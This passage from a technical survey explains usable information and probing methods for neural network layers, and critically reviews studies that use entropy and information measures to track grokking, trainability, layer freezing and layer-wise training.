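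The loss curve doesn't show what the information is about either. Suppose we replace every token in a training text with another, using an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. A language model that starts from random weights, with no built-in difference between tokens, will on average have exactly the same loss curve as before. Its credit, epiplexity estimate and regret will be the same too, whatever the text is about.

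## How much of the information in a layer can actually be used?

An encrypted message can carry all the Shannon information in the original, although a reader without the key can use none of it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of RSA, a cipher with a public encryption key. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the original from the encrypted text and the public key. Mutual information does not account for the computing this requires, so the plain text and the encrypted text have the same mutual information with whatever we want to predict.

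Mutual information also stays the same when a layer only rearranges its input, even if the label becomes much easier to read. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models give different texts different representations, before and throughout training. In billions of tests on six models, they found no two texts with the same representation, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the activations. So an untrained model's activations hold as much Shannon information about a text's grammar as a trained model's do, but training changes how hard the grammar is to extract.

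### Information relative to a class of decoders

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a decoder from a stated class $\mathcal V$, such as all linear classifiers, or all neural networks of a given size. A decoder $q$ takes a layer's activations $t$ and gives every possible label a probability. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the class can reach:

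$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|T)=\inf_{q\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{q(y|t)}\right]$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same quantity for decoders that get no activations. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y|T)$$

The class of decoders must include ones that ignore the activations, so usable information is never negative. If the class contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to $R^2$, the share of the variance that a linear regression explains.

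The arrow is there because the quantity isn't symmetric. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but hardly anyone can decrypt it, so the original has far more usable information about the encrypted text than the encrypted text has about the original.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. For linear decoders with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples. The bound depends on the norm of the activation vectors but not directly on the number of units. By contrast, the noisy-network estimator of Goldfeld and colleagues needs exponentially more samples as a layer gets wider.

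### Why the measured value is a lower bound

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, use a form that we can calculate directly. They train a decoder on the activations, measure its cross-entropy loss on separate test data, and subtract the loss from the entropy of the label:

$$I_u(T;Y)=H(Y)-L_{\text{test}}$$

With ten equally common classes, $H(Y)$ is 3.32 bits. If the decoder's test loss is 0.5 bits, the layer has 2.82 bits of usable information about the class.

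Like a network's own loss, a decoder's expected loss is the remaining uncertainty plus the bits it wastes, so

$$H(Y)-L=I(T;Y)-\mathbb{E}_t\,D_{KL}\big(p(y|t)\,\|\,q(y|t)\big)$$

The last term is never negative, so the result can't exceed the mutual information, apart from sampling error in the test data. The result falls short if the class contains no ideal decoder, or if training didn't find the best one. An overfitted decoder can give a negative value. Kleinman and colleagues got a few negative values and set them to zero.

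Xu and colleagues' definition needs one more condition to be a lower bound on the mutual information, because it starts from $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$, which can be larger than $H(Y)$. Suppose a label is "yes" 90% of the time and the activations determine it exactly, but every decoder in the class has to give one of the two answers a probability of 0.99. The best decoder has a loss of 0.68 bits without the activations and 0.01 bits with them. The difference of 0.66 bits is more than the label's entropy of 0.47 bits. This problem disappears if the class includes a decoder that always predicts the true label frequencies, which ordinary classifiers can do.

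### Two bits and their XOR

The earlier example of four inputs at the corners of a square is known as the XOR problem. The layer holds two independent fair bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The layer determines the label, so $I(T;Y)$ is 1 bit.

A linear decoder computes the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ and turns it into a probability. The scores for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as those for (0,1) and (1,0), so both classes have the same average score. Because the log loss is convex in the score, the decoder minimizes its loss by giving all four points a probability of 1/2. That loss is 1 bit, so the linearly usable information is zero.

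A nonlinear decoder needs only one hidden unit, $h=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$, which is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The score

$$10\,(x_1+x_2-2h-\tfrac12)$$

is 5 when the bits differ and −5 when they are the same. The right answer then gets a probability of 0.993, which leaves a loss of 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the usable information as close to 1 bit as we like.

Now suppose the network's next layer has two units that compute $x_1+x_2$ and $h$:

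| | $I(X;T)$ | $I(T;Y)$ | Usable by a linear decoder | Usable by a nonlinear decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Second layer | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The second layer gives (0,1) and (1,0) the same vector, so it has lost half a bit of information about the input, yet a linear decoder can now read the label. Xu and colleagues describe such increases in usable information as violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, so Shannon's inequality still holds.

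### Information that rises and then falls

Kleinman and colleagues used their measure to follow specific variables through training. In their checkerboard task, taken from neuroscience, a network gets the dominant colour of a red and green board and the colours of a left and a right target, and has to choose the target that matches the board. The target colours change sides at random, so the network needs the board's colour to work out the direction. Once a layer represents the direction, later layers no longer need the colour.

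They trained ReLU networks, including a small one with the five layer widths from the information-plane debate (10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units). At each epoch, they trained a separate decoder, with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, to read either the colour or the direction from each layer. By the end of training, the last layer of the small network had 1 bit of usable information about the direction and almost none about the colour. A larger network gave similar results on versions of the task with 10 and 20 colours.

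They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to predict only whether the number of a picture's class was odd or even. This answer holds 1 bit of information, and the exact class holds 3.32 bits. A decoder with layers of 200 and 100 units predicted both from the network's last layer. The information about the odd-or-even answer rose towards 1 bit. The information about the exact class also rose at first, although the network was never given those labels. At around epoch 100 it fell, until little was left beyond the odd-or-even answer.

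The fall depended on the training settings. It occurred with batches of 128 pictures or fewer but not with larger ones, and with initial step sizes of 0.05 or more but not with 0.01. Yet the network trained with a step size of 0.01 reached 95.8% accuracy on held-out pictures, against 96.8% with 0.05, so discarding the exact class can't have mattered much for generalisation. On CIFAR-100, where the network had to name one of 20 groups of classes, the information about the exact class did not visibly rise and then fall.

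Kleinman and colleagues tried to produce this pattern on CIFAR-100 by training on the exact classes for the first 20 epochs. Accuracy on the groups rose from 83.5% to 85.6%, which they take as support for the idea that gaining and then discarding information leads to better representations. But the network had also received more detailed labels, which alone could explain the improvement. In the checkerboard task, though, networks trained on the colour early on kept some colour information to the end and generalised worse.

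These experiments are more informative than a fall in binned information because they show which variable became harder to decode, but they don't establish that the network erased it. A stronger decoder, or the same decoder trained on more than 7,500 samples, might still have found the exact class.

### How much effort does the decoder need?

Researchers who study language models call such decoders probes. They keep the model's weights fixed and train the probe to predict a property such as a word's part of speech. Most report the probe's accuracy, which can be misleading. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced a test that gives each distinct word a random tag and keeps it the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them, and a large probe can do this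 well.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who has the activations. They calculated this with two codes. For the first, they counted the bits needed to send the probe's weights and then the labels. For the second, called the prequential code, they trained the probe on growing portions of the data, starting at 0.1%. A probe that needs many weights or many examples gives a long code, even if it ends up accurate.

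They tested both codes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with about 950,000 training words and 45 tags. With the prequential code, in thousands of bits, the results were:

| Layer | Real tags: accuracy | Real tags: code | Random tags: accuracy | Random tags: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7% | 173 | 96.3% | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 96 | 91.9% | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 115 | 89.4% | 717 |

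In layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags, but their code was much longer. The higher accuracy makes sense because a random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of a word such as "love" can depend on the sentence. The code length also includes the bits needed to learn a separate, arbitrary tag for every distinct word. The other code, which also removed units the probe didn't need, gave total lengths similar to the first code's. It left between 33 and 75 units in each of the probe's hidden layers for the real tags, and between 137 and 481 for the random ones.

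Code lengths were also more stable than accuracy. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but layer 1 always had the shorter code. In layer 0, the real tags had a shorter code than the random ones with all ten probe designs, but accuracy was higher on the random tags with eight of them.

The comparison with random weights matters more for understanding training. When Voita and Titov randomised all of ELMo above the word vectors, a probe on layer 1 identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, close to the trained model's 97.8%. But encoding the tags took 294,000 bits with the randomised model and 192,000 with the trained one. So training had made the tags much easier to learn, which the accuracies barely show.

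A short description of the probe is a good sign only if the labels also take few bits. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) applied these codes to models trained on different amounts of text. The probe's description was generally shortest for models with random weights, because the probe had learned almost nothing from them. On many tasks the description began to shrink again once the models had trained on enough text, which may mean that the properties had become more regular.

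### Recovering a layer's own input

Researchers can also use a decoder to try to reconstruct the input, which avoids having to choose a label. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026), Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi did this for nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They measured how well they could recover each layer's own input from its output, so a low score is due to that layer and not to the ones before it.

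A convolutional layer applies the same filters to one small patch of its input at a time. The researchers took one patch from each of 40,000 images, passed it through the layer, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch. They scored the reconstruction by $R^2$ on patches from another 8,000 images. The decoder's size depends on the patch size and the number of filters, not the image size, so the method works on large networks such as VGG16 and ResNet50.

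In seven of the nine networks, $R^2$ fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. The best general predictor of $R^2$ was how much each layer compressed its input, measured as the number of directions that hold 98% of the variance in the patches, divided by the number of filters. Four layers of ResNet50 with identical dimensions had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and $R^2$ values of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38.

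To isolate the effect of training, they gave each layer random weights and fed it the same patches. They did this for the nine networks and for four others trained on CIFAR images. In 10 of the 13, the trained layers were on average harder to invert than the random ones, but most differences were small. The average difference ranged from −0.10 in AlexNet to +0.04 in a ResNet18. They also copied properties of the trained weights into the random layers, one at a time. Copying how often each unit was active lowered $R^2$ in all 13 networks, and copying the directions that the weights respond to raised it in 11. In ResNet50 such effects nearly cancelled, so an average difference close to zero doesn't mean that training had no effect. All of these networks had finished training, so the study can't show when during training the changes happened.

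$R^2$ can also rank layers differently from mutual information, because it gives more weight to directions that vary a lot. Suppose a patch has two independent features with variances of 99 and 1. A layer that keeps only the first scores 0.99, and one that keeps only the second scores 0.01, although both may carry the same number of bits. The researchers calculated the mutual information exactly for Gaussian models of real patches with added noise. In two of the four layers they modelled, the trained filters carried less information than random ones but allowed a better reconstruction when the noise was low.

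### Is the decoder doing the work?

If the class of decoders included code-breaking programs, we would count an encrypted message as having a lot of usable information, even though the decoder did the work of decrypting it. Similarly, a powerful probe can find grammar in a layer whose processing has not made the grammar any easier to extract.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this worry. They argue that we should always use the most accurate probe to estimate how much information a layer contains, because it gives the tightest lower bound. But they also show that the representations of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They conclude that using probes to measure the amount of information may not be well grounded, and that researchers need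 a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Usable information provides one, so its dependence on the decoder class is not a defect in itself, but we need a reason for choosing one class over another.

One option is to choose a class of probes with the same form as the part of the network that would use the information, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They built a probe like an attention head, the component through which a transformer combines information from different words, and trained it to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. It extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits per English sentence from BERT, and much less from an untrained copy. A more restricted probe, like those in earlier work, extracted only 23 bits from BERT. But none of BERT's own attention heads computed anything close to the full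 structure. The 28 bits measure what a head of this kind could extract, which may be far more than BERT's heads do.

Other researchers keep the decoder simple, usually linear, so that it can add little computation of its own. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as larger ones on parts of speech, and worse at memorising random tags. But a simple decoder can miss information that the network uses. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried to read answers from the intermediate layers of six language models on 12 tasks. A linear method succeeded in 62 of the 72 model-task combinations, and only a small nonlinear network succeeded in another five. Every decoder failed in the remaining five, even though adding a vector to the model's activations could steer it to the right answer.

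We can also keep a flexible decoder and compare its score with a control. Hewitt and Liang subtract the accuracy on random tags from the accuracy on real ones, and call the difference selectivity. This assumes that the representation doesn't help with the random tags, which is doubtful, since any layer that makes words easy to identify also makes their tags easier to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had this problem. Its probe scored 74% on random tags and was the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, although the other tests had suggested the opposite.

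A control works better if it matches the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a model's intermediate states would help it to answer a question directly. Early states helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising a state's position in the reasoning. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. Each of the 50 original probes did better than its counterpart trained on shuffled labels.

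*Conditional probing* (2021) instead gives the decoder a baseline $B$, such as the word vectors, and measures how much the layer adds to it:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to Y\,|\,B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y|B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y|B,T)$$

The conditional measure can differ from the layer's score minus the baseline's score. If the baseline is $x_1$, the layer holds only $x_2$, and the label is their XOR, neither alone has any usable information about the label, so the difference between their scores is zero. But a nonlinear decoder given both can compute the label, and the conditional measure correctly assigns the layer 1 bit.

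Using the same decoder design and number of training samples at every checkpoint removes some of the ambiguity when we follow a network through training. Differences also seem more robust than absolute values. Spiridonov and colleagues found that larger decoders often recovered more of a layer's input, and their decoders failed both quality checks the team had set in advance. Yet in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained and a random layer, the same layer was easier to invert whether they used the linear decoder or the largest one.

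Measuring with two decoder classes is still more informative than measuring with one. In the XOR example, usable information about the label rises by 1 bit from the first layer to the second for a linear decoder and doesn't change for a nonlinear one, so the label was already present in the first layer and became easier to read. If the usable information about a variable falls during training for both a linear decoder and a much stronger one, we have better reason to think that the network has made the variable hard to recover by any practical means.

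## What can researchers do with such a measure during training?

Training a network already produces the training loss, and measuring loss and accuracy on held-out data takes little extra compute. An information measure is worth the additional compute only if it reveals something that these metrics don't, or reveals it sooner. The ratio that partly predicts benchmark scores and the curves that may separate eliciting a skill from teaching it, both described earlier, might meet this standard. Researchers have also tried to use information measures to detect hidden changes, predict whether a deep network can learn at all, steer training, and compare training runs.

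### Changes that the loss hides

Grokking is a natural test, because during the long wait before a network generalises, neither training nor test accuracy shows whether anything is changing inside it. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for changes in how neurons share information. They used the O-information of $n$ variables:

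$$\Omega=(n-2)\,H(Z)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(Z_j)-H(Z_{-j})\big]$$

Here $Z$ stands for all the variables together and $Z_{-j}$ for all of them except $Z_j$. A positive value means the variables mostly repeat one another (redundancy). For example, three copies of one fair bit give $1+0=1$ bit. A negative value means they are mostly informative in combination (synergy), as with two independent fair bits and their XOR, which give $2-3=-1$ bit. The value is always zero for two variables.

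Clauw and colleagues trained the network to add two numbers modulo 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. It had one hidden layer of 250 neurons. They trained it on 40% of the 9,409 possible sums, using five random starts for each setting. There were too many subsets of neurons to check them all, so they grouped similar neurons into ten clusters and calculated the O-information for every combination of clusters, about 1,000 in all. They took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy.

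With low weight decay, synergy rose early, fell, rose again, and then declined as test accuracy improved. With stronger weight decay, synergy had a single, larger rise, and the network generalised sooner. The runs that grokked had a small early peak in synergy, while runs with far too much weight decay had less synergy and never grokked. The comparison covers only a handful of settings, and Clauw and colleagues say that early peaks "might be indicative" but that the idea still needs statistical tests. They give no lead time or rate of false alarms. The test loss also peaked during the first rise in synergy, so researchers could already see a change without measuring synergy.

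The estimator is another weakness. Clauw and colleagues used the Gaussian copula method described earlier, which uses only the correlations between pairs of variables. It can detect synergy when one variable is the sum of two others. But if three continuous variables are related like XOR, with every pair independent, it estimates the synergy as zero.

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) finds this and similar claims of a phase transition plausible but notes that they don't converge. It also mentions a rival account in which grokking resembles the slow relaxation of glass. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) supports the general approach and cites work on the bias of O-information estimates.

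*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* makes a more specific claim about early warning. It uses the shares $p_k$ of a layer's variance that lie along each of its $d$ main directions:

$$\tilde H=-\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}p_k\log p_k$$

This measure is 1 if the variance of the representations is spread evenly across all directions and 0 if it all lies along one. It applies Shannon's formula to variance, so it describes the shape of the representations rather than how much information they carry about the input. Calculating it adds less than 1% to the resources used in training.

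The main experiment used a one-layer transformer that learned sums modulo 97 from 20% of the examples. In every run, a drop in spectral entropy preceded grokking, by an average of 1,020 steps. Grokking took 14,360 steps on average. When the researchers mixed each representation with 10% of another one, which kept the entropy from falling, grokking came about 5,000 steps later. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation is, but the mixing also makes every answer harder to read, which could cause a delay by itself.

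I'd trust the forecasts of grokking less than the observed drop in entropy. The "critical threshold" of 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, and individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. A network that groks at 0.654 does so before its entropy falls to 0.609, so the threshold gives no advance warning. On a second task, composing permutations, the researchers detected the drop before grokking in only five of ten runs, and fully connected networks showed the drop without grokking.

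The distance to the threshold explained about half of the variation in the remaining training time, compared with 7% for the size of the weights. But the comparison leaves out the loss on held-out data and the number of steps already taken. Entropy falls steadily during the plateau, so some of its predictive power may come only from tracking how long training has run.

*The Order Is The Message* (2026) also reports a fall in "spectral entropy", but calculates it from the frequencies in a network's weights, so it doesn't replicate the earlier result. The input layer's entropy fell from near 1.0 to about 0.60 in one run that generalised, and stayed almost flat for 5,000 epochs in a run with randomly ordered data. With another ordering, the output layer's entropy dropped quickly while the input layer's stayed near 1.0 for 4,000 epochs. Someone watching only the output layer would have seen a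 drop long before the input layer had formed usable representations.

### Predicting whether a deep network will train

Before training starts, researchers have no loss curve, so a measure can be useful without being more informative than one. If the random starting weights of a very deep network are too small, the activations for different inputs become more similar with each layer. If the weights are too large, small differences between inputs grow until the activations look like noise. In both cases gradients vanish or explode, and the network can't learn. Researchers usually find the workable range between these extremes by training many networks.

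Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger (2024), in *Opening the Black Box*, predict it from what they call reconstruction entropy:

1. Draw random weights for the deep network and leave it untrained.
2. For each layer, train a small one-layer network for one epoch to rebuild that layer's input from its output.
3. Chain the small networks together, so that they turn the activations of, say, layer 50 back into those of layer 49, then layer 48, and finally into an image.
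4. Compare the rebuilt image with the original, using the KL divergence between their pixel values, scaled to add up to 1. Alternatively, measure how much the rebuilt images of 100 different inputs still vary.
5. Find the depth beyond which the result stops changing. If the network is deeper than that, predict that it can't be trained.

For the second version of step 4, they treat each pixel's value across the rebuilt images as Gaussian, with an entropy of

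$$S=\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$$

and average this over the pixels. A standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.3 gives 0.2 nats, and one of 0.003 gives −4.4. If every input leads to the same rebuilt image, the value falls without limit.

The small networks have to rebuild the input because a layer might only rearrange it. If a layer shifted a digit by one pixel, the KL divergence between its input and output would rise even though no information had been lost. Because the method measures what the small networks can recover, it is close to measuring usable information. This is why the measure can differ between layers of a deterministic tanh network, even though the Shannon information about the input doesn't.

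Thurn and colleagues tested the prediction by training 100-layer tanh networks on MNIST for up to 200 epochs. The predicted range of starting weights agreed well with the range in which the networks learned. They also plotted predictions for a convolutional network and for a ResNet, whose skip connections (which carry activations past some layers) made the edges of the range less sharp. The predicted range hardly changed when they replaced the digits with white noise. The method therefore shows whether signals can travel through the random weights, but not how well the network will do on a particular dataset.

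A prediction took about 29 seconds for the MNIST network, roughly as long as three epochs of training. The claimed hundredfold speedup comes from comparing this with an earlier study in which the trainable range became visible after 300 epochs. Researchers could also compare the method with checks that take less computation and require no auxiliary networks, such as passing two inputs through the untrained network to see whether their activations converge, or measuring the gradients at each layer. The comparison with the earlier study doesn't show how much reconstruction entropy adds to these checks.

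### Freezing layers that have settled

If a layer has stopped learning, freezing its weights could save computation and perhaps reduce overfitting. Muşat and Andonie (2022), in *Information Bottleneck in Deep Learning*, tried to recognise such layers from saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of a picture that most affect the network's answer. For each layer of a VGG16 network, they measured the map's entropy (how unpredictable neighbouring pixels were), averaged over 50 training pictures. The entropy rose early in training and then levelled off. They froze a layer once its entropy had varied by less than 0.00005 over five epochs.

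On CIFAR-10, the network with freezing reached 85.67% test accuracy by epoch 30, against 85.42% without it. By epoch 60 both had reached 87.45%, with six of the 13 convolutional layers frozen. But the run with freezing took 133 minutes and the ordinary one took 72, because calculating the maps took more time than the freezing saved. Muşat and Andonie say that saving time wasn't their aim. They also chose the threshold because it worked best in practice, and they didn't compare their rule with freezing the same number of layers at random. We can conclude that some layers can stop training early without hurting accuracy, but not that entropy is a good way to find them.

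### Entropy terms in the loss

Meni, White and colleagues (2023), in *Entropy-Based Guidance of Deep Neural Networks for Accelerated Convergence and Improved Performance*, avoid estimating entropy by calculating only how much a layer changes it. For a square, invertible weight matrix $W$,

$$H(WX)=H(X)+\ln|\det W|$$

Researchers add a term to the loss that rewards a large determinant. This term measures differential entropy, which changes with the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in a layer of ten units adds 6.9 nats, even though the layer gains no information about the input and the next layer can undo the doubling.

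Their formula for convolutional layers has a worse problem. They make the filter's matrix square by adding rows that copy parts of the input, so its determinant depends only on the filter's top-left weight. A filter with a 1 in the centre and zeros everywhere else copies the image almost exactly, yet the formula gives an infinite loss of entropy. The extra term may affect training, but it doesn't control how much information the filter keeps.

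The reported gains also need careful interpretation. In autoencoders for MNIST, strong entropy terms cut training from over 40 epochs to between 8 and 10, but raised the reconstruction error from 0.003 to about 0.010. Training stopped once the error had not improved for seven epochs, so these networks had stopped improving after the first few epochs and may have got stuck rather than learned faster.

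Meni and colleagues trained nine designs of small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, ten times each. An entropy term on the first layer raised validation accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points, from baselines of 64% to 71%. For each design they picked the best of several strengths for the term, which inflates the gain somewhat.

They then trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ten classes of larger photographs, and in 17 of 18 comparisons the best result came from a network with an entropy term. But each comparison set six networks with the term against one without it. If the term had no effect, one of the six would still come first in about 15 of 18 comparisons on average, and in 17 or more about a quarter of the time. Without the term, ResNet-50 scored from 74.8% to 79.2% under the same training settings, a wider spread than the claimed gain of 2–3%.

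### Training one layer at a time

Ordinary training uses backpropagation, which carries the error from the output back through every layer, so the computer has to store all the layers' activations until it has finished. Training layer by layer needs less memory, but each layer then needs an objective of its own. Lyu, Wu and Du (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, attach a temporary classifier to each block of layers and minimise its cross-entropy loss plus a small multiple of the block's matrix-based entropy:

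$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_i\lambda_i^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=1.01$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the examples in a batch, scaled so that the eigenvalues add up to 1. For a batch of 128 examples, the entropy ranges from 0 bits when all the representations are the same to 7 bits when they are all very different. Penalising the entropy pulls the representations together, while the classifier keeps the classes apart.

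Test accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Training method | Five-layer network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 84.63 | 93.02 | 75.61 |
| Layer by layer, classifier loss only | 83.27 | 90.40 | 69.72 |
| Layer by layer, classifier loss and entropy | 84.66 | 91.73 | 72.03 |
| Information objective without classifiers | 61.56 | 68.98 | 53.45 |

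The entropy term seems to help, though the second row is an earlier method that may differ in other ways. On the hardest task, the term closes about two fifths of the gap to backpropagation. The last row is the HSIC bottleneck, which replaces mutual information with another measure of dependence. It does much worse, so most of the useful signal probably comes from the classifiers.

The new method beat backpropagation by 0.5 percentage points on two collections of traffic signs. In the smaller collection, that difference is about six of roughly 1,200 test images, and Lyu and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between repeated runs. The practical case for the method therefore depends on the memory it saves, which any layer-by-layer method would also save.

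### Comparing training runs

Liao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Neural Network Representations During Training Using Noise-Resilient Diffusion Spectral Entropy*, wanted a measure that still works for wide layers and noisy data. They calculate how similar each pair of representations is and convert the similarities into the probabilities of a random walk from one data point to another. From the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix of these probabilities, they get

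$$S_t=-\sum_i a_i\log a_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{|\lambda_i|^t}{\sum_j|\lambda_j|^t}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps in the walk. More steps shrink the small eigenvalues, which mostly reflect noise, relative to the large ones, which reflect the main groups in the data.

For example, suppose 100 data points give two eigenvalues of 1 and 98 of 0.1. With $t=1$ the entropy is 6.3 bits, and with $t=3$ it is 1.5 bits, close to the 1 bit that two equal groups would give. The measure resists noise because the choice of $t$ determines what counts as noise. Calculating all the eigenvalues takes about eight times as long when the number of data points doubles, so researchers have to work with samples.

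*Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry* (2024) applied the measure to three groups of 200 image classifiers. The networks in each group started from the same weights but trained with different step sizes, momentum and weight decay. In all three groups, the more accurate networks tended to have higher diffusion spectral entropy. Accuracy also rose with the variance within classes, whereas Sakamoto and Sato found that this variance fell as their network began to generalise.

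So high entropy went with good performance in these classifiers, while low spectral entropy went with it in the grokking experiments. The measures and tasks differ, but in either case we would need to know whether high or low entropy is better before using it to choose between runs. If we have labelled test data, measuring accuracy is simpler and more reliable. A measure like this could be more useful when there are no labels, because it doesn't need them.

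### When the settings create the transition

A measured curve can change suddenly even when the network changes gradually. Suppose two groups of activations start 1 unit apart and the distance halves every 1,000 steps. With an estimator that can't resolve differences below 0.1, the groups appear to merge at about step 3,300. With a resolution of 0.01, they appear to merge at about step 6,600. We should therefore repeat the measurement with other settings and check whether the transition stays in the same place. For Clauw and colleagues' result, this would mean trying more or fewer than ten clusters. They also scaled the values to run from 0 to 1 before plotting them, which can make a small fluctuation look large.

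Settings that adjust to the data can also cause problems. Lyu and colleagues base their similarity scale on the distances between neighbouring examples, which has the advantage that stretching all the activations equally doesn't change the result. But if the classes become tighter while staying the same distance apart, the scale shrinks, the classes look less similar, and the entropy estimate can rise, whereas a binned estimate would usually fall.

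*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) defines spectral entropy using the frequencies in a layer's list of activations. The order of that list is arbitrary in a fully connected layer, so renumbering the neurons can change the entropy without changing what the network does.

### Trends and absolute values

Some uses require the actual number of bits, so an estimator with an unknown bias isn't good enough for them. A bound on the test loss is guaranteed only if the information in the weights is no larger than the value we put into the bound, so an underestimate can make it invalid. If the estimate is off by a factor of two, a claim about memory capacity based on it will be too.

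Researchers need only a reliable trend to decide when to freeze a layer, find the range of starting weights from which a network can be trained, or compare two checkpoints of one network. The estimate can be far too high or too low as long as the error stays about the same. But the error can change during training, because the scale and spread of the activations change. Researchers can partly check for this by repeating the measurement with random inputs or an untrained copy of the network. A trend that also appears there can't be due to what the network learned from the data.

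Warning thresholds depend on a measure's absolute value rather than its trend. In the spectral entropy experiments, networks grokked at values of 0.589 to 0.605 on the modular tasks and 0.655 on permutations. To use such a threshold on a new task, researchers would first have to train similar networks on that task until they grokked.

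## Can amounts of information show what a representation means?

Knowing that a layer has 1 bit of mutual information with a label doesn't show how the layer encodes that information or whether the network uses it. Researchers have tried to learn more by measuring how information is divided among neurons, pixels or learned features. These methods can often locate information about a variable that researchers have already named, but they are much worse at discovering which variable a layer represents.

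### The same bit in three layers

Suppose a label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we compare three layers, each with three neurons that output 0 or 1:

| Layer | What the neurons do | $I(T;Y)$ | Effect of removing one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-neuron | The first equals the label, and the other two are unrelated coin flips | 1 bit | The label is lost only if we remove the first |
| Parity | The label is 1 when an odd number of neurons are on, and any two neurons look like unrelated coin flips | 1 bit | The label is always lost |
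| Copying | All three equal the label | 1 bit | Nothing is lost |

The one-neuron and parity layers also hold the same amount of information about the input, the other axis of the information plane. If eight equally likely inputs each produce a different pattern, both layers hold 3 bits about the input. A linear decoder can read the label from the one-neuron layer but not from the parity layer, so linearly usable information distinguishes those two, though it doesn't distinguish the one-neuron layer from the copying layer.

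We also can't tell from any of these numbers why a neuron whose activity correlates with the label turns on. It might respond to the shape of a digit, or to a colour that always accompanied that shape in the training pictures.

### Finding the neurons that carry a class

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to find the neurons that pass on information about a particular class. They divide a hidden layer into a group of neurons $T_R$ and the remaining neurons $T_0$, and define the relay information of the group as

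$$I_R=I(X_{\text{in}};X_{\text{out}};T_R\,|\,T_0)$$

Here $X_{\text{in}}$ is the correct digit and $X_{\text{out}}$ is the network's answer. For three variables, $I(A;B;C)$ means $I(A;B)-I(A;B|C)$, the part of the dependence between $A$ and $B$ that disappears once we know $C$. The whole hidden layer determines the answer, so apart from rounding errors the formula simplifies to

$$I_R=I(X_{\text{in}};X_{\text{out}}\,|\,T_0)$$

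This is how much the answer still reveals about the digit to someone who already knows the activations in $T_0$.

They tested the measure on MNIST networks with 20 hidden neurons, rounding each activation to one of two values. As a control, they combined ten small networks into one, each with two hidden neurons and trained to recognise a single digit, so they knew in advance which two neurons carried information about each digit.

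Twenty neurons form more than a million possible groups, and checking them all took about 24 hours. Hintze and Adami instead started with all 20 neurons and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal lost the least information. This method took 210 calculations and about 30 seconds, and fewer than 0.9% of the possible groups held more information than the groups it found.

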